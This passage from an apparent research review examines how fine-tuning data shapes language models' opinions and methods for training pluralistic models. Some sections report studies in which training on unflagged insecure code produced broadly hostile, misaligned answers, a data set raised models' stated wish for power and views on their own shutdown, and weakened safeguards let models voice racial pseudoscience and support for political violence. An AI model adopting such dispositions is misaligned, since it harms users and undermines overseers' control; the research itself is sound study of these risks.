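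The tone of the training data affected the model even when the facts were right. Another group of data sets contained three kinds of answers to 100 questions about food safety: scientific, pseudoscientific, and accurate but written in the voice of a wellness magazine that contrasts pure food with contaminated food. Here the judge scored how credulous the model's answers were. The accurate wellness set raised the score by 0.48 on health and by 0.46 on hiring. Much of that increase could just be the tone carrying over, since the judge was told to score style and ignore correctness, and the score rose by 0.27 even on questions about hobbies.

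The better evidence comes from 40 prompts in which a user describes a dangerous false belief or plan, such as cutting down on insulin. The original model scored 0.74 for pushing back, and training on either of two data sets that would have passed a fact-check lowered that score. It fell to 0.58 after training on the accurate wellness answers, and to 0.59 after training instead on marketing copy for food supplements in which every claim had research support.

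Data that a company might write for its own staff also had large effects. Fifty answers to managers' questions about hiring, pay and office attendance produced a leftward shift about 90% as large as the one from the left-leaning economics set. The answers consistently took one side on disputed matters, though they never argued about national politics. For example, they warned against requiring five days a week in the office and treated women's higher departure rate as a systemic failure. A search for political topics would miss most of this slant. A reviewer would have to check whether a reasonable manager could have given different advice in each case, and then whether all the answers lean the same way.

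### Mathematics scores and generic data

Developers often repeat a standard test after fine-tuning to check that it hasn't damaged the model. Graham and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model scored 94.6%, and all but one of the fine-tuned models scored within a percentage point of that. The exception, the model trained on pseudoscience, fell to 78.4%. The country-music model scored 95.5%, even though its politics had reversed. A mathematics test can therefore detect some kinds of damage, but a good score is almost no evidence of whether the model's outlook has changed.

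A common precaution is to mix in generic data. The researchers added 200 everyday and coding requests, answered by the original GPT-4.1, to the 200 economics examples. The average shift from the left-leaning data fell from +0.20 to +0.10, but all ten subjects still shifted significantly. The shift from the right-leaning data fell from −0.20 to −0.02, with only the environment and science still affected. Graham and colleagues suggest that dilution works better on a shift that goes against the model's existing lean. They tried only one ratio, so it is unclear how much generic data would have been needed to offset the left-leaning set. Dilution had less effect in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but they measured opinions on the questions used in training.

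### Why narrow data spreads

The best-known case of narrow fine-tuning data having broad effects involves code, not politics. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, and weaker models hardly showed the effect.

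In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, and the same code did not have this effect. Betley and colleagues infer that the model responds to the intent its examples imply as well as to their content. On this account, a model trained on slanted economics answers learns what sort of person writes them, and then answers other questions as that person might. The music data offers some support for this account. Training on answers in the voice of a snobbish classical-music professor moved GPT-4.1 right on personal relationships and left on the environment, a mix that fits the professor's character better than a political party's positions.

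Another possibility is that almost any fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training. The extremity scores partly fit this. The score of the model trained on right-leaning economics rose to 0.28 on the hard-right prompts, but also from 0.11 to 0.31 on the hard-left ones. Leading questions drew racial pseudoscience from some of the fine-tuned models and support for political violence from others. Partisan training can also make a model much more likely to take sides. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff et al., 2025) found that GPT-3.5 declined to take a position on 93% of the political statements tested, while versions fine-tuned on liberal or conservative data declined on less than 2%. Still, weaker safeguards can't explain why training on left-leaning and right-leaning answers to the same economics questions moved the models' answers on ordinary topics in opposite directions.

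Some of the spread may be just word association. When Graham and colleagues asked which way to turn at a fork in the road, the original model chose to turn right 45% of the time, and the models trained on left-leaning economics did so 36% to 38% of the time. By contrast, *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that training a model to support particular teams changed its answers to nine political questions, with no clear reason for the direction of the changes.

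If implied intent is the main cause, the wording of the questions matters as much as the answers. In the economics data, a user asked a neutral question and the assistant gave one school's view as its own. If the user had asked how a free-market economist would answer, the same reply would have faithfully followed the request, like the insecure code requested for a class. Writing the data this way might stop the slant from spreading to other topics, and it would also teach steerable pluralism. Neither study tested this with opinions.

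Mixing in benign data may also work better against broad misalignment than against a political lean. In follow-up work that Betley and colleagues cite, broad misalignment appeared only when insecure code made up at least 75% of the examples. The left-leaning economics set still had a broad effect when it made up 50%. This comparison is rough because the models and the added data may have differed.

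### Previewing side effects with a prompt

Fine-tuning and testing a model for every candidate data set takes a lot of compute. Few-shot prompting takes much less because it requires no training. The developer puts a few examples from the data into the original model's prompt and gives it the test questions. Graham and colleagues used five examples at a time, described them as the model's own previous answers, and told the model to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. They repeated this with five random draws. They call the gap between the fine-tuned and the prompted model "amplification", but this differs from the amplification of a mixture of opinions, which compares a model with its data.

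| Training data | Same subject, prompted | Same subject, fine-tuned | Other subjects, prompted | Other subjects, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics | +0.17 | +0.24 | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| Right-leaning economics | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.01 | −0.20 |
| Classical-music professor | 0.00 | −0.18 | +0.11 | −0.03 |

For the left-leaning economics data, the prompting preview showed about three quarters of fine-tuning's effect on other subjects. For the right-leaning data, it showed almost none of the effect, and on criminal justice it showed a slight shift in the wrong direction. The preview for the classical-music set also had the wrong sign, although the real effect was close to zero. With the accurate wellness answers, prompting raised credulity on health questions by 0.14 and fine-tuning raised it by 0.49.

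Graham and colleagues also tried the preview on two data sets from other teams. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the first teaches it to say that it is conscious, and also changes its stated views on matters such as its own shutdown. Across 20 such views, the fine-tuned model expressed each one 31.5% of the time on average, and the prompted model 27.4%. These averages are close, but the preview was far off on some views. The fine-tuned model expressed a wish for more power 51% of the time, against 87% for the prompted one. The second data set contains insecure code, and fine-tuning on it causes broad misalignment. Putting examples of the code in a prompt did not reproduce that misalignment at all.

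Graham and colleagues find the largest gaps where the fine-tuned model says things that safety training would normally prevent, since a prompt seldom overrides that training. A shift in the preview is therefore a good reason to revise the data before training. If the preview shows no shift, that is only weak evidence of safety, and the developer still has to train a model and test it on subjects outside the data.

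### Opinion data and general knowledge

Training a model to match a population's answers can also affect its knowledge. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to reproduce the percentages in OpinionQA. The trained model's average Wasserstein distance from Americans' answers was 0.13 on questions left out of training, while the original model's was 0.22 across the data set.

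More than half of that gain may have come from lower confidence alone. In the same study, evening out the original model's probabilities by a single fixed amount reduced the distance to 0.17, without any training or change in which answer was most likely. Lower confidence could also partly explain why training on almost any one topic improved the match on the others. The gains were largest between related topics, such as from politics to trust in institutions, so the model probably learned something about opinions as well.

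After the opinion training, the model did worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with 57 subjects. In almost all of the 15 subjects the study reports, accuracy fell and the model spread its probability more evenly over the options. The study suggests that training on answer letters disrupted the model's use of letters in general. The model's free-text answers to eight questions, including one on the capital of France, looked the same as before. This fits that explanation, but eight questions is a small sample.

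Another way to describe this result is that the data taught the model to divide its probability among A, B, C and D whenever it saw such options, and the model then did so on settled questions too. That would explain the rise in uncertainty but not the loss of accuracy, because evening out the probabilities wouldn't by itself change the top answer. Including settled questions in the same format, each with its one correct answer, would be a sensible precaution, but the study didn't try it.

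Training on a second data set, taken from the American quiz show *Family Feud*, had nearly the opposite effects. The model's accuracy on MMLU rose and its uncertainty fell. Contestants on the show guess how 100 people answered questions such as what people read besides books. The explanation proposed in the study is that the quiz data contains everyday knowledge and has a different format from the test, but this could not be checked.

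The quiz-trained model was worse at stories and jokes. It broke off about one story in three, and it usually gave the set-up of a joke without the punchline. A simple explanation is that the model learned to stop early because every training answer was a word or two long. The study instead calls this a loss of creative ability, but the jokes the model began were more varied than the original model's. Short survey answers could similarly teach a model to state a worldview's positions without giving reasons, so the fine-tuning data needs to include explanations if the model is supposed to produce them.

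### New facts and false statements

A data set about many worldviews will probably contain facts the base model never learned, such as the teachings of a small religious movement. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested how learning such facts affects the rest of a model's knowledge. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it could already recall reliably and 8,000 new facts it could not recall at all, then tested it on other facts it could already recall reliably. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. When they trained only on familiar facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which false statements became more common as the share of new facts grew.

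Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations for why learning new facts can make a model less accurate about old ones. The model might learn to answer every question whether or not it knows the answer, it might run out of room to store facts, or new facts might disturb stored facts that resemble them. They tested these by teaching the model invented facts. When the invented places had realistic names, learning that one of them was in Greece led to errors about real cities such as Milan. When the names were random strings, the model lost almost no existing knowledge, even with a million new facts. This favours the third explanation. If it also holds for beliefs, teaching a model about one little-known denomination could introduce errors about similar ones, so it is worth testing the model on those too.

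Kaplan and colleagues found two remedies. Training only the model's attention layers, which pass information between words, kept accuracy on the old facts at 93%, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones. The second, self-distillation, adds a penalty when the model's answer probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy made early in training. It reduced the loss of accuracy to about 2 points and let the model learn nearly all the new facts. On 15,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, it reduced the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7. The same penalty might also slow a deliberate change in the model's opinions, because it penalizes any move away from the copy's answers, but they tested only facts and general instruction-following.

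Another approach is to remove unfamiliar facts from the data. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split each training answer into separate claims and had a second model write five questions about each factual claim. The base model answered every question twice. They kept a claim if at least two questions produced a supporting answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one. About 79% of the factual claims passed, and the second model rewrote the training answers without the rejected ones.

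Qwen3 4B was asked for biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 36% of its claims after ordinary fine-tuning and 56% after training on the rewritten answers. The second model made fewer unsupported claims largely because it said less. The number of supported claims also fell, from 5,061 to 2,561, and the model declined to answer about 252 of the people instead of 4.

That trade-off is awkward for a model that should cover many worldviews. A base model has usually seen far more text about Catholicism than about Jainism, so the filter would probably cut more from the answers about Jainism, and the model might learn to decline questions about it. Becker and colleagues consider fine-tuning a poor way to add knowledge. They recommend supplying documents with the question, or training further on large amounts of text before fine-tuning. Their filter also keeps any claim that the prompt already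 contains. A training example about Jain ethics could therefore include a reliable passage in the question and explain it in the answer, so that the model is trained to present the view without having to recall the facts.

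## Training methods that aim at pluralism

The fine-tuning experiments described so far mostly used ordinary training methods on data that researchers had slanted or filtered. Other researchers have designed the data and the training together so that several views survive. Their methods differ mainly in the output they train the model to produce: a response that contains many views, a set of percentages, or the answer that one particular person would give next. Most tests used open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, so the largest models may respond differently.

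### Rewarding a response for the views it covers

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to set out several views on a question even when the user doesn't ask for them. They began with ValuePrism, a collection of 218,000 social situations, each with views that a language model wrote and people reviewed. They removed the many near-duplicate views and had a language model write more until every situation had at least five.

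The reward comes from a small model that compares sentences, so the researchers train that model first, to judge whether two sentences express the same view. The main model then goes through SFT on 16,000 examples, which teach it to list views in a fixed layout and follow the list with a readable summary. Last comes GRPO on 12,000 situations. The reward for a response is

reward = coverage (up to 1.5) + uniqueness (up to 0.3) + layout (up to 0.2)

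Coverage depends on the share of the data set's views that the response matches, and uniqueness depends on the share of the response's views that don't repeat one another. Two sentences match only if each is the other's closest counterpart, and each can count only once, so that one vague sentence about fairness can't match several views. When Fu and colleagues dropped this rule, a 3-billion-parameter model's score on situations with five views fell from 54.6 to 39.4 out of 100.

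Without the uniqueness reward, responses kept getting longer during training as the model added text to raise its coverage. But the reward's weight has to stay small, because the score fell from 54.6 to 43.7 when uniqueness counted as much as coverage.

The reward does not penalise views that nobody holds, because positions the model makes up lower neither the coverage part nor the uniqueness part as long as they are distinct. A developer who used this method would need a separate check on validity.

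On situations kept out of training, Qwen3 8B scored 27.3 before training and 47.2 after, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 39.2. GPT-5.4 and the untrained Qwen3 8B were both given a prompt that asked for several views. The score is the average probability, estimated by a separate language model, that the response supports each view in the data set. Those views are the same kind of machine-written text as the training data, which favours the trained model. On an adapted version of the benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, where the views come from people's votes, training raised Qwen3 8B's score from 0.34 to 0.43, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.44. So the method seems to improve coverage of views that people hold, but by about a quarter, compared with nearly three quarters on its own test. The test questions were about values and politics, so it is unclear whether the trained model would also offer five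 perspectives on a factual question, such as the age of the earth.

### Survey percentages as the target

For distributional pluralism, the training target can be the survey result. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) built a data set called SubPOP to do this in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*. Each training example pairs a survey question with one of 22 groups of Americans, such as people who live in the South. The model reads both and assigns a probability to the letter of each answer option. Training reduces KL(P‖Q), where P is the distribution of the group's actual answers and Q is the model's distribution. Suh and colleagues used LoRA to train base models on the training set, which has 3,229 questions from Pew surveys.

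They tested the models on Pew questions from OpinionQA that were not in the training data, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and each group's.

| Method | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| The same share for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Mistral 7B, best prompt | 0.153 | 0.175 |
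| Mistral 7B, trained on SubPOP | 0.096 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B, trained on SubPOP | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Sampling error in the surveys | 0.031 | 0.033 |

After training, the 7-billion-parameter model was closer to people than a prompted model ten times its size.

A model can reduce such distances just by becoming less confident, so Suh and colleagues checked whether theirs was using the group's name. Among real people, opinions differ more between groups that are further apart in education. The trained Llama 2 7B reproduced this pattern across six levels of education, although its training data included only two of them, while the prompted base model did not reproduce it. For groups that the data never mentioned, such as age bands, training closed about 45% of the gap between the prompted model and the sampling error, nearly as much as the 47% for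 groups in the data.

Training on a random quarter of the data produced 72% to 78% of the total improvement. Further gains seem to require much more data, since the trend suggests that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much to get from 0.096 to 0.07.

SubPOP teaches a model how common each answer is, but not why people give it. In the experiments on side effects, training a very small model on OpinionQA percentages also lowered its general-knowledge scores. This kind of training therefore suits a model used to pilot surveys better than one used to explain beliefs to pupils.

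### Learning to follow a new person or population

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) aimed to train a model to pick up an unfamiliar pattern of answers from a description or a few examples. They turned more than 40 sources into over 90 tasks. Many tasks contain one person's answers to a series of questions, and others contain poems in a particular format or random draws from a distribution. A training sequence might begin with the description "one resident's answers to a city survey" and continue with that resident's questions and answers in random order. They computed the cross-entropy loss only on the answers.

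The model learns different things from early and late answers in a sequence. When predicting the first answer, it has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything such a resident might say. By the tenth, it has seen nine answers and does best by adjusting its prediction to fit them. One sequence in five omits the description, and the model isn't trained on the first answer in that sequence, so it also learns to predict from examples alone.

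Sorensen and colleagues first compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 on these tasks. Companies' usual instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On tests of general ability in the same format, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The tuned models could still work out a task from examples, but the examples were less effective at overriding the models' prior expectations.

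The table averages results over the three model families. The first row gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence (the square of the distance defined earlier) from target distributions, most of which come from people's answers. The other rows give the number of different valid answers in 100 attempts at tasks with many possible answers.

| Measure | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
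| Divergence from the target, lower is better | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |
| Different valid answers, description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Different valid answers, description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

Accuracy scores can hide the damage that instruction tuning does to a model's calibration. When Gemma predicted a person's next answer in the World Values Survey from earlier ones, the instruction-tuned version was right 40% of the time and the Spectrum-tuned version 43%. But the instruction-tuned version's probabilities were off by 22 percentage points on average, compared with less than one point for the Spectrum-tuned version. Calibration matters in uses such as tutoring, where a wrong guess about a pupil's outlook does less harm if the model treats it as uncertain.

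Spectrum Tuning mostly matches the base model on steering and seldom beats it. Its main advantage is making the base model's variety available from a description alone. The resulting model is a weaker assistant than an instruction-tuned one, and it often fails to meet requirements such as a word limit.

The choice of data accounts for part of the gain. Training on 3,900 sequences of varied human answers and similar material gave a divergence of 0.086, while training on the same number of sequences from tasks that test knowledge and ability gave 0.111. Sorensen and colleagues also applied the full method to instruction-tuned models, whose divergence fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same value they reached when starting from base models. Instruction tuning had evidently hidden the range of answers without erasing it, which fits Lake and colleagues' argument that fine-tuning mostly selects from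 what a base model can already do.

### Cultural data that the model writes itself

Good survey data is scarce for many countries, so Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, had a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B write the training data for steering it towards a given country's views. Their method, CultureSPA, starts from 260 World Values Survey questions but doesn't use people's answers to them. The model writes about 13,000 similar questions and answers each 19 times, once by default and once as a person from each of 18 countries. When its answer as a person from one of those countries differs from its default answer, the question and the country-specific answer go into the training data. This produced 62,127 examples for SFT, each with a prompt that names the country.

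Xu and colleagues scored the models on World Values Survey questions, where 100 would mean giving every country's most common answer. Training raised the average from 66.2 to 67.3. Prompting the original model to consider how the country's culture relates to others did as much, raising it to 67.5. When the prompt also included some of the country's real answers as examples, the original model scored 67.7 and the trained one 69.1, so training can still help when combined with better prompting.

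The idea behind the filter is that an answer that never changes probably reflects the model's own bias. Xu and colleagues found support for this when they trained on the unchanged answers instead, and the model's answers moved further from those of Asian and African countries. But a changed answer is still only the model's guess about Kenyans, and may be a stereotype. The filter also removes every question where the model gives the same answer for Kenyans as it does by default, so the data contains only differences. The scoring cannot detect a caricature, because a model that attributes the majority view to every Kenyan gets full marks. Wu and Bodhwani recommend including test questions on which groups barely differ, which are particularly important for testing a model trained this way.

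### Community models that advise a main model

In the earlier *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) used LoRA to train six versions of Mistral 7B, each on news or social media text with a left, centre or right leaning. Each of these community models generates a comment on a given question, and a larger main model uses the comments.

For Overton pluralism, the main model summarises all six comments in one response. For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested perspective and bases its answer on it. For distributional pluralism, it answers once per comment, and the system averages the resulting probabilities, weighting each community by its share of the population. The main model needs no further training, so a developer can use a commercial model whose weights are secret.

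In the original tests, this helped with all three forms. When ChatGPT answered OpinionQA questions as a member of a named group, it gave the group's most common answer 56% of the time, compared with 53% for the best alternative. On GlobalOpinionQA, the distance between the answers and national survey results fell by about 15% on average. Feng and colleagues also added a seventh model, trained on descriptions of African cultures, which brought the answers for Nigeria and Kenya 6.7% closer to the survey results while preserving the match with other countries.

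The summary is a weak point because it reflected only about half of the community models' comments, and a third of its sentences contained material that no community model had supplied. A reader can't tell which views are missing or what the main model added.

Later systems divide the work in the same way but use different components. Ethos (2025) has one model play several personas in place of the community models, and Cultural Palette uses components for different cultures. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) proposes showing users the outputs as "distinct, contestable voices". That would avoid the losses in the summary, but it would give users more to read.

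### Steering without changing the weights

The previous section's experiments showed that fine-tuning on one subject, even with accurate data, can change a model's answers on others. This is a reason to avoid fine-tuning altogether. A developer can instead change the model's activations, the numbers its layers produce while it processes text. This leaves the weights unchanged, and the effect ends when the developer switches it off.

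Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, apply this to all three forms of pluralism. They use a pool of 31 values, including tradition, fairness, karma and several ethical theories. For each value, they collect pairs of texts that differ only in their stance on it and calculate the direction v in which the activations differ. Adding a multiple of v to an activation h pushes the model towards that value:

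h′ = h + λv

The number λ sets the strength of the push. A small classifier chooses λ for each input so that the push is no stronger than necessary. For each question, another classifier picks the six most relevant values, and the model writes a separate comment under each. A main model then summarises, selects or combines the comments, much as in Modular Pluralism.

On health questions, VISPA raised the share of listed values that a response covered from 21% to 36% with Llama 2 7B as the main model, and from 27% to 35% with ChatGPT. Prompted personas covered more of the values with both Qwen2.5 models, at 44% and 43% compared with VISPA's 37% and 38%. On general questions with Llama 2 13B, the two methods tied on coverage, but VISPA came much closer to the target distributions of answers, with a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.25 compared with 0.38. VISPA's advantage over a good prompt is therefore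 clearer for distributional pluralism than for Overton pluralism.

The fixed pool also limits what VISPA can represent. In Zheng and colleagues' example of destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies, the reference values include property rights, environmental protection and the rule of law. VISPA selected benevolence, justice, virtue ethics, harmfulness, utilitarianism and achievement. These are reasonable ethical categories, but someone worried about damage to the sea might not find that concern among them.

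Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2025), in *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback*, calculate a direction in a model's activations from 50 annotated examples. They run the model on each example with and without an annotator's written comment in the prompt, and the direction is the average difference between the resulting activations. Adding it to the model's activations on a new question imitates the effect of including a comment in the prompt. To make the differences cleaner, they first convert the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents them as a long list of features, few of which are active at once.

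On GlobalOpinionQA, steering reduced the Jensen–Shannon distance from 0.35 to 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.41 to 0.29 for Gemma 2 9B. Supplying comments with every question reduced it further, to about 0.24 for both models. Gemma also reached 0.29 with three examples in the prompt, but it then almost never ranked the majority answer first, far less often than the steered model did. This suggests that the examples merely made Gemma spread its probability more evenly.

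Results on legal tasks were mixed. In hate speech detection, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms improved from 15 to 30 out of 100 for Llama but fell from 37 to 21 for Gemma. The comments for GlobalOpinionQA were synthetic, so 50 examples from real people might work less well. Luo and colleagues note that the method needs an existing sparse autoencoder, which can take more compute to train than a LoRA fine-tune, and that steered models produce more nonsense. Steering also can't supply knowledge that a model lacks.

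### One model or many

Developers who want several worldviews must therefore choose between training one model on all of them and training a separate model for each. The case for one model is that views are easier to learn together. A model trained on Methodist, Catholic and Jain answers can learn how these traditions differ and apply that to a group it hasn't seen, as the SubPOP models did with age bands. One model is also cheaper to run, and it can relate the views to one another without a summary that drops half of them.

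Xu and colleagues tested this by training one model on the data for all 18 countries and a separate model for each country. The original model scored 66.22.

| Share of the generated data | One model for all countries | One model per country |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65.52 | 66.19 |
| 40% | 66.47 | 65.75 |
| 60% | 66.56 | 66.23 |
| 80% | 66.63 | 66.44 |
| 100% | 67.29 | 66.75 |

Joint training did better than training a separate model for each country, except with the least data, when neither approach beat the original model. Xu and colleagues suggest that the joint model learned how cultures relate. It may instead have done better because it had more practice at the task. With all the data, it trained on about 62,000 examples, while each country's model trained on about 3,500. The differences are also under one point.

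Later comparisons with Modular Pluralism favour a single model more strongly.

| Tested by | Measure | Modular Pluralism | One model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | Distance from American groups' answers, lower is better | 0.285 | 0.094 to 0.106 after training on SubPOP |
| Fu and colleagues | Coverage of views from people's votes, higher is better | 0.389 | 0.428 after reinforcement learning |
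| Zheng and colleagues | Coverage of values in health questions with ChatGPT, higher is better | 18% | 27% with no extra training |

In the first test, Modular Pluralism did worse than giving every option the same share, which would have scored 0.178. It did improve the choice of the most common answer, and Suh and colleagues attribute its poor distance score to training that identifies a likely answer without modelling the full split. In the health test, it covered fewer values than the plain model for six of the seven main models. However, all three teams were promoting rival methods, and communities defined by political news and social media are a strange source of views on medical ethics.

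The best argument for using many models is that a developer can correct one without disturbing the rest. When Czolgowski and Iyasele trained a single model on the answers of five American groups, its average distance from Chinese respondents rose by 50%. Feng and colleagues added an African component, and their system still matched respondents elsewhere. Separate components are also easier to inspect, and a community could check its own before anyone used it. Ziems and colleagues point out that many communities, particularly Indigenous groups, don't want their data and opinions collected for training AI. If a community agreed and later changed its mind, a developer could delete its component, which would be much easier than removing the community's influence from shared weights.

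Sorensen and colleagues also raise the possibility that giving good chat answers and faithfully representing a range of answers conflict too deeply for one model to do both well. Developers would then need one specialised model for conversation and another for estimating what people think.

Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, give a mathematical argument for combining many simulated respondents. If each respondent always gives the same answer to a question, none can match a 60/40 split, but a weighted group can. Their system prompts a model with many invented profiles and uses regression to find a small set whose weighted answers reproduce known survey results. On Pew surveys it improved on prompting baselines by 41%, at about 80 cents per survey, and it was competitive with a fine-tuned survey model while using less than 3% of the training data. The argument does not require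 separately trained models, because one model can play all the profiles, and a model trained on SubPOP can express a 60/40 split in its own probabilities. The chosen profiles also do not represent real communities. A profile may receive a weight of 0.2 only because that helps the combined answers match the survey results, so it would be a poor guide to what any group believes.

Any system that combines components also depends on how the developer divides people into groups. Suppose a system gives each component equal weight and has one model for cyclists and one for shopkeepers. If the developer splits the cyclists' model into commuters and leisure riders, cyclists' influence rises from a half to two thirds, even though no one's views have changed. Wu and Bodhwani observe that population weights avoid this only when the components divide the population properly, and that no weighting can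 recover a community that has no component. A single model has a similar problem, because the number of training examples from each group determines that group's weight.

The two designs are fairly similar, since the six community models in Modular Pluralism all came from the same version of Mistral 7B and differ only in what LoRA training added. The accuracy results support training shared weights on examples that name their perspective. A developer could do that and add a separate LoRA component for any community that the shared model represents badly or that wants control over its own portrayal. None of these studies tested that combination.

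## Studies with human raters: whom to ask and what to show them

Preference training starts with people comparing answers, and a view can be missing from the data they produce for two reasons. The developer may recruit nobody who holds the view, or may recruit people who hold it but never show them an answer that expresses it, so that they can only pick the answer they mind least. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a data set can therefore have very diverse participants and still record a narrow range of opinions. The theory of preference training implies that later steps cannot restore a view lost in either way.

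### Linking each rating to a person

Older preference data sets include almost no information about the people who gave the ratings. HH-RLHF, which Bhatia and colleagues used in their experiments, has 169,352 comparisons from 115 people and no record of who made each one. Nobody can check whether any of the raters were religious, or whether religious raters chose differently from the others.

PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Its 1,500 participants had conversations with models, often about values, and rated the answers. A developer can use these links to compare groups, to give more weight to a group with too few raters, or to check whether people who prefer the same answer about marriage also agree about schools.

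*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes two gaps in PRISM. Only one person rated the answers to each prompt, so a Catholic and an atheist may seem to want different things only because they asked different questions. The answers were also too alike, even though they came from 21 different models.

### Twenty-one models with similar values

To compare people's preferences with what models offer, Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. For each prompt they selected three answers, two from opposite ends of a scale of values and one balanced. Every participant saw 20 prompts in a language of their country and picked a favourite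 from these three answers and an ordinary one by Llama 3.3 70B.

The analysis used two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression. A person's position on the first scale was the average of their choices, with a secular choice counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional one as 0. The second scale was scored the same way.

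In all five countries, most people were near the middle, but substantial numbers fell into each of the four combinations of values. The 21 models answered the same prompts in their own words, and GPT-4o placed their answers on the scales. In English, nearly all the models' scores were both secular and self-expressive. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each scale and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both. The models leaned the same way but less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

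The 41% is a rough figure, because some of the spread among people is due to chance. Each person's position is based on about seven choices per scale. Someone with no leaning who picked at random among the three answers would score 0.29 or lower, or 0.71 or higher, about a quarter of the time. But chance can't explain why all the models lean in the same direction.

### How four similar answers hide a disagreement

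Developers usually generate the answers for raters by running a model several times independently on the same prompt. Answers drawn this way can differ in wording and still express the same values. Zhang and colleagues found that a set of four included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably help.

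The following example, with invented figures, shows how this affects the data. A user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", and the same 100 raters choose their favourite reply from each of two different sets of four.

| Set | Reply | 50 religious raters | 50 other raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Healing takes time, so be patient with yourself | 20 | 21 |
| Similar | Talking to a friend may help | 15 | 14 |
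| Similar | A grief counsellor could support you | 9 | 10 |
| Similar | Try writing down your memories | 6 | 5 |
| Different | Healing takes time, so be patient with yourself | 6 | 26 |
| Different | May your faith comfort you and others pray with you | 33 | 2 |
| Different | Stay close to your family and mourn together | 9 | 10 |
| Different | I can help you plan the funeral | 2 | 12 |

The two groups appear to want the same thing when the replies are similar, and a developer might conclude that a rater's religion makes no difference. But when an equally good sample of people sees the different replies, two thirds of the religious raters choose one that almost nobody else wants.

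Zhang and colleagues' remedy is *negatively correlated sampling*, which means drawing answers so that each one makes others of the same kind less likely. They do this with a prompt that asks a single model for four responses at once that "represent diverse values", so each answer is generated with the earlier ones in context. This raised the share of sets containing a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%, although the prompt named neither.

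Independent sampling would need many more answers to achieve this. If p is the chance that a single answer is traditional, then n independent answers include at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is the same for every prompt, a 15% chance with four answers implies a p of about 4%. Reaching 60% would then take about 23 answers, which is too many to ask a rater to read.

The next test was whether the choice of answers affects training. Zhang and colleagues paired the prompts from PRISM with three kinds of answers: answers that one Llama model wrote independently of each other, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and answers that a single Llama model wrote together. GPT-4o stood in for raters with known values, for example by always choosing the more traditional of two answers. The researchers then tried to use these choices to steer two Llama models, through examples in the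 prompt, SFT, DPO and GRPO.

After fine-tuning on answers drawn independently, even from 21 models, the new model expressed the target value better than the original only about half the time, as expected by chance. After fine-tuning on answers written together, it did so about 70% to 90% of the time. This fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that preference training changes a model's opinions when the two answers in a pair disagree. But GPT-4o both labelled the data and graded the results, so the test doesn't show that a person with traditional values would recognise them in the trained model.

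Even with negatively correlated sampling, four sets in ten contained no traditional answer, and what counts as a diverse value still depends on the model. A view the model hasn't learned will not appear, and one it has learned badly may appear as a caricature that the view's real supporters reject. Wu and Bodhwani recommend looking for perspectives that models commonly omit and recording who proposed and validated each one. In practice, this means asking people to write some of the answers.

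### The Community Alignment data set

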